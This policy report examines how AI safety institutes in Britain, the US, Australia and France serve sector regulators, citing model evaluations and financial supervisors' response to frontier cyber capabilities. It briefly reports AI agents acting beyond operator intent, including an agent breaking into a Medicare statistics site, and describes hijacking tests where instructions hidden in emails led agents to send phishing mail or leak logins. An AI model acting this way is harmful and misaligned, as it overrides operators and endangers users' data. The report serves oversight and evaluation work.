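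Ministers also offered regulators £10 million to develop their own tools and skills. Split equally among a dozen regulators, this would be about £830,000 each, enough to employ roughly eight engineers for a year at £100,000 apiece. With their own money, regulators can choose what to buy without waiting for the institute, but they also end up recruiting from the same small pool of specialists. The government admitted that some regulators were less prepared than others, and asked a number of regulators to publish, by 30 April 2024, how their current capability compared with what they needed. It planned to use the replies to help decide whether to give regulators a statutory duty to apply the principles. The replies could also have served as a list of work for the institute.

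The 2024 document describes one case in which the institute would turn to regulators. If its tests revealed a potentially dangerous capability, it would, "where appropriate", raise the matter with the developer and work with the government's existing risk and regulatory bodies. This process starts with the institute's own discovery rather than a regulator's question, so it would not help a supervisor who wanted to know whether a bank's chatbot gives bad credit advice.

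The UK government also gave a fictional example that shows why regulators might need more. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's general-purpose model. The training data contained biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who claims discrimination. Equality law can usually be applied to the accountancy firm but is difficult to apply to anyone further up the supply chain. An equality regulator investigating the case would want to know whether the fault was in the model, the recruitment tool or the way the firm used it. If it was in the model, the same bias might appear in a product that a health regulator oversees, and a single test could serve both regulators.

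In 2023 the institute would have been a natural place to send that question, since its founding paper listed biased outputs among the first subjects for evaluation. The institute changed its focus along with its name in 2025, which made the request harder to justify. Staff could still answer the equality regulator, but only by setting aside announced priorities.

An agreement with a named regulator could make up for a vague mandate. The institute has no publicly known memorandum or joint programme with Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, the Financial Conduct Authority or the medicines regulator, although unpublished arrangements may exist. By February 2024, three months after its founding, it already had testing partnerships with the American institute and the government of Singapore, and it has since signed agreements with AI developers. Those partners have models, laboratories or test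 methods to offer in return. A sector regulator mostly has questions to ask, though it also has knowledge of its field that the institute may not realise it needs.

### American plans for federal agencies

The June 2025 statement that created the American centre gives domestic regulators little to rely on beyond a general reference to other federal agencies. That reference would let the centre work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within its mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce also expected the centre to collaborate with the Bureau of Industry and Security. That bureau is a regulator, but it controls exports of sensitive technology, and its questions about AI also mostly concern national security.

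The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, recommended that NIST, including the centre, publish guidelines and resources to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. It also recommended that the centre convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations. In fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, the plan called for NIST to bring together companies, academics and public bodies to speed up the development of national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity.

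A further recommendation named the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, as examples of agencies that could enable regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI products under supervision. The Commerce Department would support them through NIST's work on evaluation. This is about as close as American policy comes to asking the centre's parent agency to help a sector regulator, though the purpose was to get products into use faster. A regulator worried about a product already on sale would have to rely on the guidelines and the meetings.

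As far as public documents show, the administration has carried out only part of this. NIST's draft AI 800-2 would help an agency that runs its own tests, but in 2026 the resources meant specifically for federal agencies were still on NIST's list of tasks. The twice-yearly meetings have no known public record, though they could have taken place in private. There is also no known finished standard for healthcare, energy or agriculture, and no known sandbox in which the centre has tested products for the FDA or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

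An American regulator has another option that doesn't depend on the plan. The Economy Act allows one federal agency to pay another for services the second can provide, so the FDA could pay NIST to run a test. The payment would help with the centre's small budget, though less with its shortage of specialists, and NIST could still decline the work.

### How a request might travel in Australia

When Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton announced the country's AI safety institute in November 2025, Charlton described it as "working directly with regulators". The ministers also expected it to advise on where legislation needed updating. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists support for regulatory action among the institute's purposes. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by the law firm MinterEllison,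 names the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, among the bodies the institute would coordinate with.

On its website, Australia's AI Safety Institute also links its support for regulators to a wide range of laws, covering privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. The equality regulator in the British example would find it easier to get help from the Australian institute, because its question about a biased recruitment tool falls within those subjects.

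The institute offers these regulators "technical information and insights". It doesn't say whether it will test a particular product on request, or how soon it will reply. According to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025), the institute's job is to "monitor, test and share information", which could mean a private report on one chatbot or a general bulletin about many. Ayres and Charlton went further, saying the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The institute has no known power to order a company to do anything, so they most plausibly meant that it would supply evidence to a regulator that does.

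The institute's website describes no procedure for requesting help, but the institute's structure suggests how a request would work. If the Information Commissioner wanted to know whether a retailer's chatbot could be tricked into revealing customers' addresses, the commissioner's staff would contact the institute, which is part of the industry department. The institute's managers would decide whether the work was worth the time. They could give it to their own specialists or bring in a technical partner, such as the national science agency CSIRO or the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security. The institute would report its findings, and the commissioner would decide whether the retailer had broken privacy law.

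If the managers said no, the commissioner's best hope would be a minister. The Australian Government has assigned its AI safety priorities to individual ministers. The Attorney-General is in charge of a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, and an assistant Treasury minister is looking at consumer law. A minister with a deadline could press the industry minister to find the staff. But several ministers could do this in the same month, and the institute has only about A$7 million a year, so its help would probably go to regulators with influential ministers ahead of those with urgent cases.

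A named contact and a promised response time would be easy to set up and make the system less dependent on influence. For now, the institute's website offers general enquiries forms. A recent case shows what can go wrong when no route is specified, although it involved a company's report rather than a regulator's request. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website in June 2026. OpenAI told the government three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox.

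The breach has since led to a plan for a new regulator, which may become the institute's most demanding client. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for an authority that would enforce safety and security standards on frontier AI companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the institute on technical oversight and compliance monitoring.

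This regulator would ask the questions that safety institutes are best equipped to answer, such as whether a developer's security controls work and what its newest model can do. Sector regulators might benefit, because compulsory evaluations could reveal weaknesses in models that banks and hospitals also use. But their own requests might equally come last. A small institute working with a regulator that can impose heavy penalties on the world's largest AI companies won't easily spare two specialists for a retailer's chatbot. If the legislation gives the institute new work without new money, its second goal is likely to suffer.

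### France's INESIA and the regulators' data scientists

In January 2025, France created the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) by joining four existing bodies, without setting up a new legal entity. They are the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of data scientists founded in 2020 to help public authorities regulate digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate direct INESIA. Its stated tasks include supporting AI regulation, studying national-security risks, and testing models' performance and reliability.

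PEReN matters most here because it had regulators as clients before INESIA existed. It provides code, data analysis and technical advice to government departments and to independent authorities such as Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, and CNIL, the data-protection authority. These authorities keep their legal powers and make their own decisions. In 2020 PEReN mostly handled questions about recommendation systems and app stores, but someone who can collect thousands of results from a video platform and look for a pattern has many of the skills needed to test a chatbot.

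If Arcom suspects that a chatbot on a video platform recommends dangerous diets to teenagers, its staff can take the question to PEReN without going through INESIA's directors. Arcom and PEReN would agree on what counts as a dangerous recommendation, which accounts to simulate and how many conversations to collect. PEReN would run the test, and Arcom would decide whether the platform had broken the law. If the test required attacking the underlying model, PEReN could ask colleagues at ANSSI or Inria for help, and INESIA gives all of them a reason to cooperate.

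The French medicines regulator would start from a weaker position. PEReN developed through work on platforms, and its staff may have no experience with the questions about patients and clinical evidence that a hospital's diagnostic tool raises. LNE would often be the better choice, since testing products is what it ordinarily does. There is no known published procedure for sending a request to INESIA as a whole and having it passed to the right member, so a regulator that doesn't already know PEReN has to work out for itself which of the four organisations to approach.

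Under France's design, a regulator that one member turns down may still get help from another, because each has its own staff and budget. The disadvantage is that the four organisations share responsibility, so none of them has to answer for a request they all refuse. Australia's single institute would find it harder to avoid blame for a refusal.

### What a refusal means for the regulator

All of these arrangements work well enough while the institute is willing to help. If it refuses, the regulator's remedies depend on the arrangement's legal basis, which may be a duty to help, a power to help, or only a government statement that the institute should help. The law differs between countries.

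| Basis for help | What it requires | What a regulator can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The institute must respond to certain requests | Ask a court to review the refusal, or report the breach to ministers and parliament |
| Power | The institute may help and decides for itself | Improve the request or offer to pay; go to court only if the institute decided unlawfully |
| Statement of intent | Nothing in law | Complain to ministers or a parliamentary committee, or find help elsewhere |

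The British and Australian promises and the recommendations in the American plan are statements of intent, although in the American case the Economy Act adds a power to do paid work. PEReN offers more certainty in practice because the French government founded it by decree to give regulators technical help, but regulators still have to compete for its time.

Suppose a medical regulator has eight weeks to decide on an application for the clinics' triage tool and asks the institute to test it. The institute refuses because a developer is about to release a new frontier model. If the two have only a statement of intent, the regulator can write to a minister, who will probably side with the institute if the new model looks dangerous. If the institute has a legal power to help, the regulator might offer to pay for a contractor to do the work under the institute's supervision. If the institute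 has a legal duty to help, the regulator could go to court, but the eight weeks would be over long before the hearing.

A duty to answer regulators is therefore useful mostly because of what it makes an institute do before they ask. The institute has to keep some staff free for them, and it can cite the duty when it asks the finance ministry for money. If answering is optional, the institute will tend to use those staff for whatever seems most urgent, which in a year of rapid AI progress will nearly always be work on the next model.

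Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is an example of a firmer connection. It requires the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, to coordinate their work and maintain a memorandum explaining how. The duty applies only as far as it is compatible with each authority's own objectives and the burden is not out of proportion to the benefit. A similar duty for an AI institute would probably have similar exceptions, and a busy institute could often use them to avoid coordinating.

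An institute and a regulator can sign a memorandum without a new statute. They could agree on a contact on each side, a reply to every request within ten working days, a number of specialist days per year and who pays. Such an agreement usually can't be enforced in court. But the medical regulator with eight weeks to spare would benefit more from a clear refusal on the tenth day than from a legal right it has no time to use. After a refusal, it could still commission a university or ask the company for more evidence.

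### Proposals to put the institutes on a statutory footing

The British institute has worked without a statute of its own since 2023. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it more independence from ministers. No such law has followed. In the summer of 2026 the government instead brought the institute closer to the prime minister.

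Pressure for legislation has grown since then. In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described incidents over the summer in which AI agents did things their operators hadn't intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the institute had reported one of its own. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

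In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, praised the institute's hundred-plus specialists and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The comparison slightly overstates the institute's powers, because factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the institute can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

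The government's immediate plans concern a different law. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks. One idea is a system for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are also studying how government should respond when an incident involves AI agents.

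This could matter more to sector regulators than a bill about the institute would. Britain's existing rules on the cyber security of essential services rely on authorities in each sector, including Ofcom and the energy regulator Ofgem. If a water company or a hospital had to report that an AI agent had escaped its controls, the authority that received the report would have a specific reason to call the institute. The institute would then get information from the field that its tests can't provide. The government still has to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and service operators.

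*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models. Other gaps are the absence of independent verification of developers' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so a response is due early in 2027.

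In the United States, the House bill to write the centre into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or move its work elsewhere by internal decision. The bill would authorise funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate legislation each year.

The Senate was meanwhile working on a broader AI framework. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by government and compulsory independent audits of advanced models (ARI, 2026). If private firms did the audits, the centre might set their methods and have more time for other agencies, but if the centre did the audits itself, sector regulators would face the same competition for staff as in Australia.

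A statute can give an institute permanence, money and access to models without giving regulators' requests any higher priority. To help regulators, a bill would also need to specify whose requests the institute must answer, how quickly, and how much of its staff it should reserve for this work. No British or American proposal is known to contain such a clause.

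## Testing and advice supplied to public authorities in the UK and US

The British and American institutes can help other public bodies without a statute, and both have done so. In the United States, most of the help has gone to security agencies, and the federal government's purchasing agency also has an agreement to receive help. Among sector regulators, Britain's financial authorities are the best example. In spring 2026 the UK institute found that an AI model could attack a simulated company network from start to finish. Within weeks, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury told banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks. It is harder to establish whether the institute's work caused that response.

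### Joint testing with American security agencies

On 20 November 2024 the American centre, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, announced a taskforce that it would chair, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency, ten energy department laboratories and the homeland security department's cyber security agency. The members were to pool experts and equipment, develop new tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber security and critical infrastructure.

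The taskforce addresses a problem common to all the institutes, which is that testing a model and judging its answers take different expertise. An AI engineer can ask a model a thousand questions about radioactive material but can't judge which answers would help someone build a weapon, while a scientist at a national laboratory who can judge them may never have tested a model. A medicines regulator and an institute could divide the work in the same way, with the regulator's pharmacologists writing the test cases and the institute running them.

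No such regulator was among the founders. The health department's member was the National Institutes of Health, which conducts and funds medical research. The FDA, which is part of the same department, was absent, as was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Regulators may be among the newcomers, but NIST gave only the number. The taskforce's workload has also grown, because leading American developers agreed in 2026 to submit upcoming models for testing before release.

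TRAINS is good evidence of an agreement, the second of the four grades, and the private tests that the centre has since built with other federal agencies also suggest delivery. The known recipients, however, work on weapons, intelligence, cyber defence and research. The cyber security agency might still warn a bank supervisor about a model's hacking ability, but the supervisor would not learn about bad credit advice through the taskforce, because nobody on it is looking for that.

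### American evaluations of Chinese models

The centre's best-known published tests compare Chinese models with American ones, a job that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it in 2025. In September that year CAISI, as the centre was then called, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. At least four more reports followed, covering Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested in April; CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*; CAISI, 2026) and Kimi K3 (tested jointly with the British institute; CAISI, 2026).

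| Chinese model | Report | Main American comparisons | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Performance, cost, security, censorship | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship | 40% on a cyber benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
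| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Capabilities, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | Overall level of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Leading American cyber models | Writing exploits, attacking a simulated network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated attack, against 28.5 |

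To arrive at a figure such as eight months, the centre treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the models' successes and failures, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

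The single score covers very uneven results. V4 Pro got 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but 44 per cent on a private software test, compared with GPT-5.5's 78. A hospital that wanted a model to answer science questions and a bank that wanted one to rewrite old software would draw different conclusions from the same report.

The centre's independent tests gave clearly different results from DeepSeek's own figures, which put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones, which a developer can't train on. A regulator who receives a company's own test scores has good reason to want the same kind of check.

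The centre's testers seem to have reported what they found, at least until the centre stopped publishing its research and Congress began asking why. The political setting gives some reason for suspicion, because the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates" when the first report came out. But the centre also published results that did little to support that message. V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

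Sector regulators could make the most use of the hijacking tests. The centre set up AI agents in a simulated workplace and hid an attacker's instructions in material such as emails, calendar entries and documents. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details. If a bank lets an agent read customers' emails, its supervisor could reasonably ask which model the agent runs on and what would stop it from following instructions hidden in an email.

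The answer would still depend on the bank's set-up. The centre ran GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models it compared on its own servers, and it cautioned that the developers' online services might give different results. GLM-5.2's score on a benchmark for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) also differed between reports. It was 21.4 per cent in the centre's report of 8 July and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later. The difference is small, but a regulator who cited either number in an enforcement case would need to say which report it came from.

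In its first report, the centre addressed its warnings to application developers, consumers and those responsible for national security. Regulators can also read the reports, but by the standard used for free software, publication does not count as delivery unless a regulator is known to use them.

### Help for government buyers

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole American government and runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and use chatbots, code generators and document summarisers. In March 2026 the centre signed a memorandum of understanding with the GSA. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help develop ways to test AI systems in the course of users' real work. The two bodies will also prepare guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for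 measuring how well they perform afterwards. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reports that the centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing itself. The GSA said the goal was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

This is closer to what a sector regulator needs than most of the centre's published work, because it concerns a finished tool in the setting where it is used. Suppose an agency wants software to summarise letters from the public about a proposed rule. A benchmark score for the underlying model is weak evidence of whether the summaries leave out objections. To find out, testers could take 100 real letters, have staff mark the objections in each and count how many appear in the summaries.

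The FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission also need office software, so they could benefit from the agreement as customers. A test that helps the FDA choose a summariser for its own staff wouldn't inform a decision on a medical device, so it wouldn't count as shared capacity in the sense used here. It could still lead to shared capacity, because staff who have learned to check a summariser for missing objections can ask better questions of a company whose product summarises patients' records.

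A buyer's task is easier than a regulator's in other ways. Companies that want a federal contract will usually provide a test account, while a regulator may face a company that resists testing. The GSA can prefer one product because it did slightly better than another, but a regulator needs legal grounds to refuse a licence. The memorandum is second-grade evidence, and the GSA signed it as a purchaser.

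The British government, too, has benefited early from its own AI expertise. The Cabinet Office reported in October 2026 that two pilots using frontier AI for cyber defence had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Ministers plan to extend the work, which protects the public services that government runs. But regulators can't learn from it whether a private hospital or an energy company is equally well protected.

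### What the British institute found about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release. The company said the model had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities. Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK institute had early access to the model and could compare it against cyber test results going back to 2023.

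*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the AI Security Institute used. In one kind, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them.

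Real attacks combine many skills over hours or days, so the institute also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

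Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The average number of steps uses more of the information from each attempt and is better for comparing models. The result also depends on how much computing is allowed. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap.

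The institute noted that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and lacked the security software that companies often install, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model had also been given access to the network at the start. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The distinction matters for finance because a large bank has security staff on duty around the clock, while a small firm that processes payments for it may not.

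On 13 May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the original Mythos Preview had failed on it. Shah (2026) quoted the new results two days later in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

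In July, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer was about to let anyone download it, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. The test came less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, and was evidence for supervisors that restricted access would give banks much less than several years to prepare.

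### How the financial authorities responded

| 2026 | Official action |
|---|---|
| April | Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warns of major cyber security risks from Mythos |
| 15 May | The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury publish a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience |
| July | The Bank launches a forum where large financial firms share experience of AI in cyber defence |
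| August | Bailey warns the G20 that the risks won't stop at national borders |
| November | The Bank confirms that its 2027 resilience test will include a frontier AI scenario |
| December | Planned exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous AI-related incidents |

Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported Bailey's April warning alongside the joint statement. In that statement, which the FCA published on its website, the three authorities wrote that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber operations, at greater speed, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They expected the danger to grow as more advanced models became available.

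They then set out what firms should do. Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should be able to find, rank and repair vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. Firms should also know which outside software and services their networks depend on, limit who can reach sensitive systems, and consider using AI in their own defences. They should also be able to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

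The authorities added that they didn't intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, agreed that the statement imposed no new requirements but called it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret existing ones. A new interpretation can change a firm's obligations in practice. A bank that takes a month to repair serious flaws might have satisfied its supervisor in 2025, but it may struggle to defend that timetable under the same rule if attackers with AI can exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery.

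Later measures went beyond advice. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will examine how individual institutions and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to probe a firm's defences. The Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber security. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

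The sequence of events and the content of the advice both fit the idea that the institute's tests influenced supervisors. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems properly and keep thorough logs, and the authorities warned that firms which had neglected such fundamentals would become more exposed. But much of this is standard security advice that any competent adviser would have given after reading about Mythos.

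A more likely connection between the institute and the financial authorities is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security. The institute and the NCSC published joint advice on how defenders could use and prepare for frontier AI. The financial authorities directed firms to the NCSC's guidance and to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group through which they engage with firms. The NCSC also takes part in the new forum with the FCA and the Treasury, according to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*. The main text of the joint statement does not mention the institute, nor does the Bank's description of the forum's participants.

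Supervisors could also get information directly from a developer. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had identified in the financial system's cyber defences. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies. The institute can also help them by checking whether the developer's account of its model's abilities is accurate, but only the developer's briefing has a documented connection with a financial authority.

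On the four grades, the joint advice with the NCSC is evidence of delivery, though the NCSC isn't a sector regulator. The institute has very likely delivered technical help to the Bank and the FCA, and it is plausible that they have used it in supervision, but no known public document confirms either. If the Bank cited the institute's results when publishing the scenario for the 2027 test, the case would reach the fourth grade.

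Supervisors in other countries were reaching similar conclusions. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported Bailey's message to the G20 on 31 August. Nine days later, in the Bank for International Settlements paper *When machines attack*, Yong (2026) called frontier models a game changer because they reduce the skill, time and money needed for a sophisticated attack. Yong added that the same models can help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents faster.

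### The Treasury Committee's wider complaint

This response was quick, but in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach to AI in financial services. The committee asked for stress tests designed around AI, and for FCA guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply when firms use it.

The 2027 test partly meets the MPs' request on stress tests. It covers attackers who use AI to disrupt payments or shut customers out of their accounts. The MPs were also worried about a market shock in which AI plays a part, for example if many trading systems react to the same news by selling the same assets. A bank that recovers fully from a cyber-attack could still be unprepared for such a shock.

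Cyber resilience is even less relevant to the request on consumers. If a bank's chatbot encourages a customer in arrears to borrow more, fixing the bank's security flaws quickly doesn't help that customer. The institute's Mythos tests can't help the FCA with such a case, because they measure whether a model can break into a network. The MPs complained about harm from AI that financial firms use themselves, while the documented exchange of expertise concerns AI that criminals use against those firms.

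### Online safety, children, personal data and medicine

The institute has also done research that seems suited to regulators outside finance. Its largest study of persuasion, published in 2025 with university researchers, involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing the subject with a model. The instructions developers gave a model and the further training they did after its initial training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

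This finding is about frontier models in general and would be valuable background for Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, or for the Electoral Commission. But changing someone's mind about a tax policy is legal, and so is much inaccurate political argument, so Ofcom would need to connect the result to something the law forbids or a service has a duty to prevent. The study can support guidance or a proposal for new law more easily than an order against a particular company.

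The institute's work on emotional reliance is closer to a regulator's concerns. In a survey of British adults, about a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and about 4 per cent did so every day. The institute also studied an online community of companion chatbot users. During service outages, more of them posted about symptoms similar to withdrawal. The findings suggest that a minority of users depend heavily on these products, though people who post there are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users.

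For child protection, Ofcom would need evidence about children and about how a given companion app behaves when a 14-year-old says they have stopped seeing their friends. A survey of adults can show that emotional use is common enough to justify an investigation, but investigators would have to test the app. The studies can't show whether Ofcom has used either line of research in its decisions. They are published, so every regulator can use them, and a citation in Ofcom's guidance would move them directly to the fourth grade.

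The institute works with the Home Office, a ministry, on child sexual abuse. This field poses an unusual problem for testers, who can't simply ask a model to produce an abuse image and score the result, because creating one is a crime. Even a capable institute therefore needs legal permission to answer a regulator's most obvious question, whether a model can produce these images.

The Information Commissioner could make more direct use of the Mythos results. UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of protection and the risk. Evidence that an AI model can break into a weakly defended network changes that assessment. If a retailer lost customers' addresses in 2027 because it had ignored security updates for a year, the commissioner could cite the institute's public warning as a reason the retailer should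 have known better. The retailer could reply that the institute tested a simulation without defences, but that argument would be weak coming from a company that had neglected its updates.

In medicine, the same evidence from hacking tests is relevant to hospital networks and the medical devices that connect to them. A regulator could ask a manufacturer how quickly it can repair a newly discovered flaw in an insulin pump. For a diagnostic tool, the main questions are how often it misses diseases and how often it raises false alarms, which hacking tests don't measure.

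### Why finance was the best match

In the Mythos case, the risk to the sector was a frontier capability itself. The institute and bank supervisors both wanted to know what an attacker could do with the model. An attacker doesn't need the bank to buy or install anything, so testers have no bank chatbot to connect and no customers to imitate. This removes much of the gap between testing a model and testing a system, although the test still doesn't cover the bank's defences.

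The supervisors could also use an imprecise answer. In a resilience test, they assume that a severe event has happened and ask whether firms could cope. They need to know that an attack is realistic, but it makes little difference whether a model succeeds in 20 or 50 per cent of attempts. A medicines regulator deciding on the clinics' triage tool would need a more precise answer, because a tool that misses 1 emergency in 50 is much safer than one that misses 1 in 5.

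A match between the test and the risk does not fully explain the Bank's response. Hospitals, water companies and energy suppliers face the same attackers and often have older equipment, but their regulators did not respond as visibly. In October the government was still exploring how to strengthen the rules that protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks.

Finance had advantages that long predated Mythos. The Bank already ran resilience tests and intelligence-led security tests, so it could add an AI scenario to the resilience tests and update the security tests without waiting for Parliament. Existing rules on operational resilience gave it a basis for telling firms to act. An existing industry group could pass on advice, and the governor could get a briefing from the developer. If a regulator of hospitals or water companies built similar tests, it could incorporate the institute's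 next warning into them.

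## Sector programmes in Japan, Korea and Singapore

A test of Claude Mythos could inform bank supervisors, but a health ministry with doubts about a symptom-checking app needs a test of the app itself. Public bodies in Japan and Singapore have done more of this product testing than the British and American institutes, and South Korea has written a list of sensitive uses into law. But in all three countries, sector regulators have been less involved than companies or science and technology ministries.

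### Japan's council of ministries

Japan founded its AI safety institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body for computing and cyber security. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a council above the institute that includes the Cabinet Office, 12 other ministries and agencies, and five research and technology bodies. The government uses the council to agree its AI safety policy, and the institute then works on test methods and standards that fit that policy. A separate steering committee decides important questions about how the institute operates.

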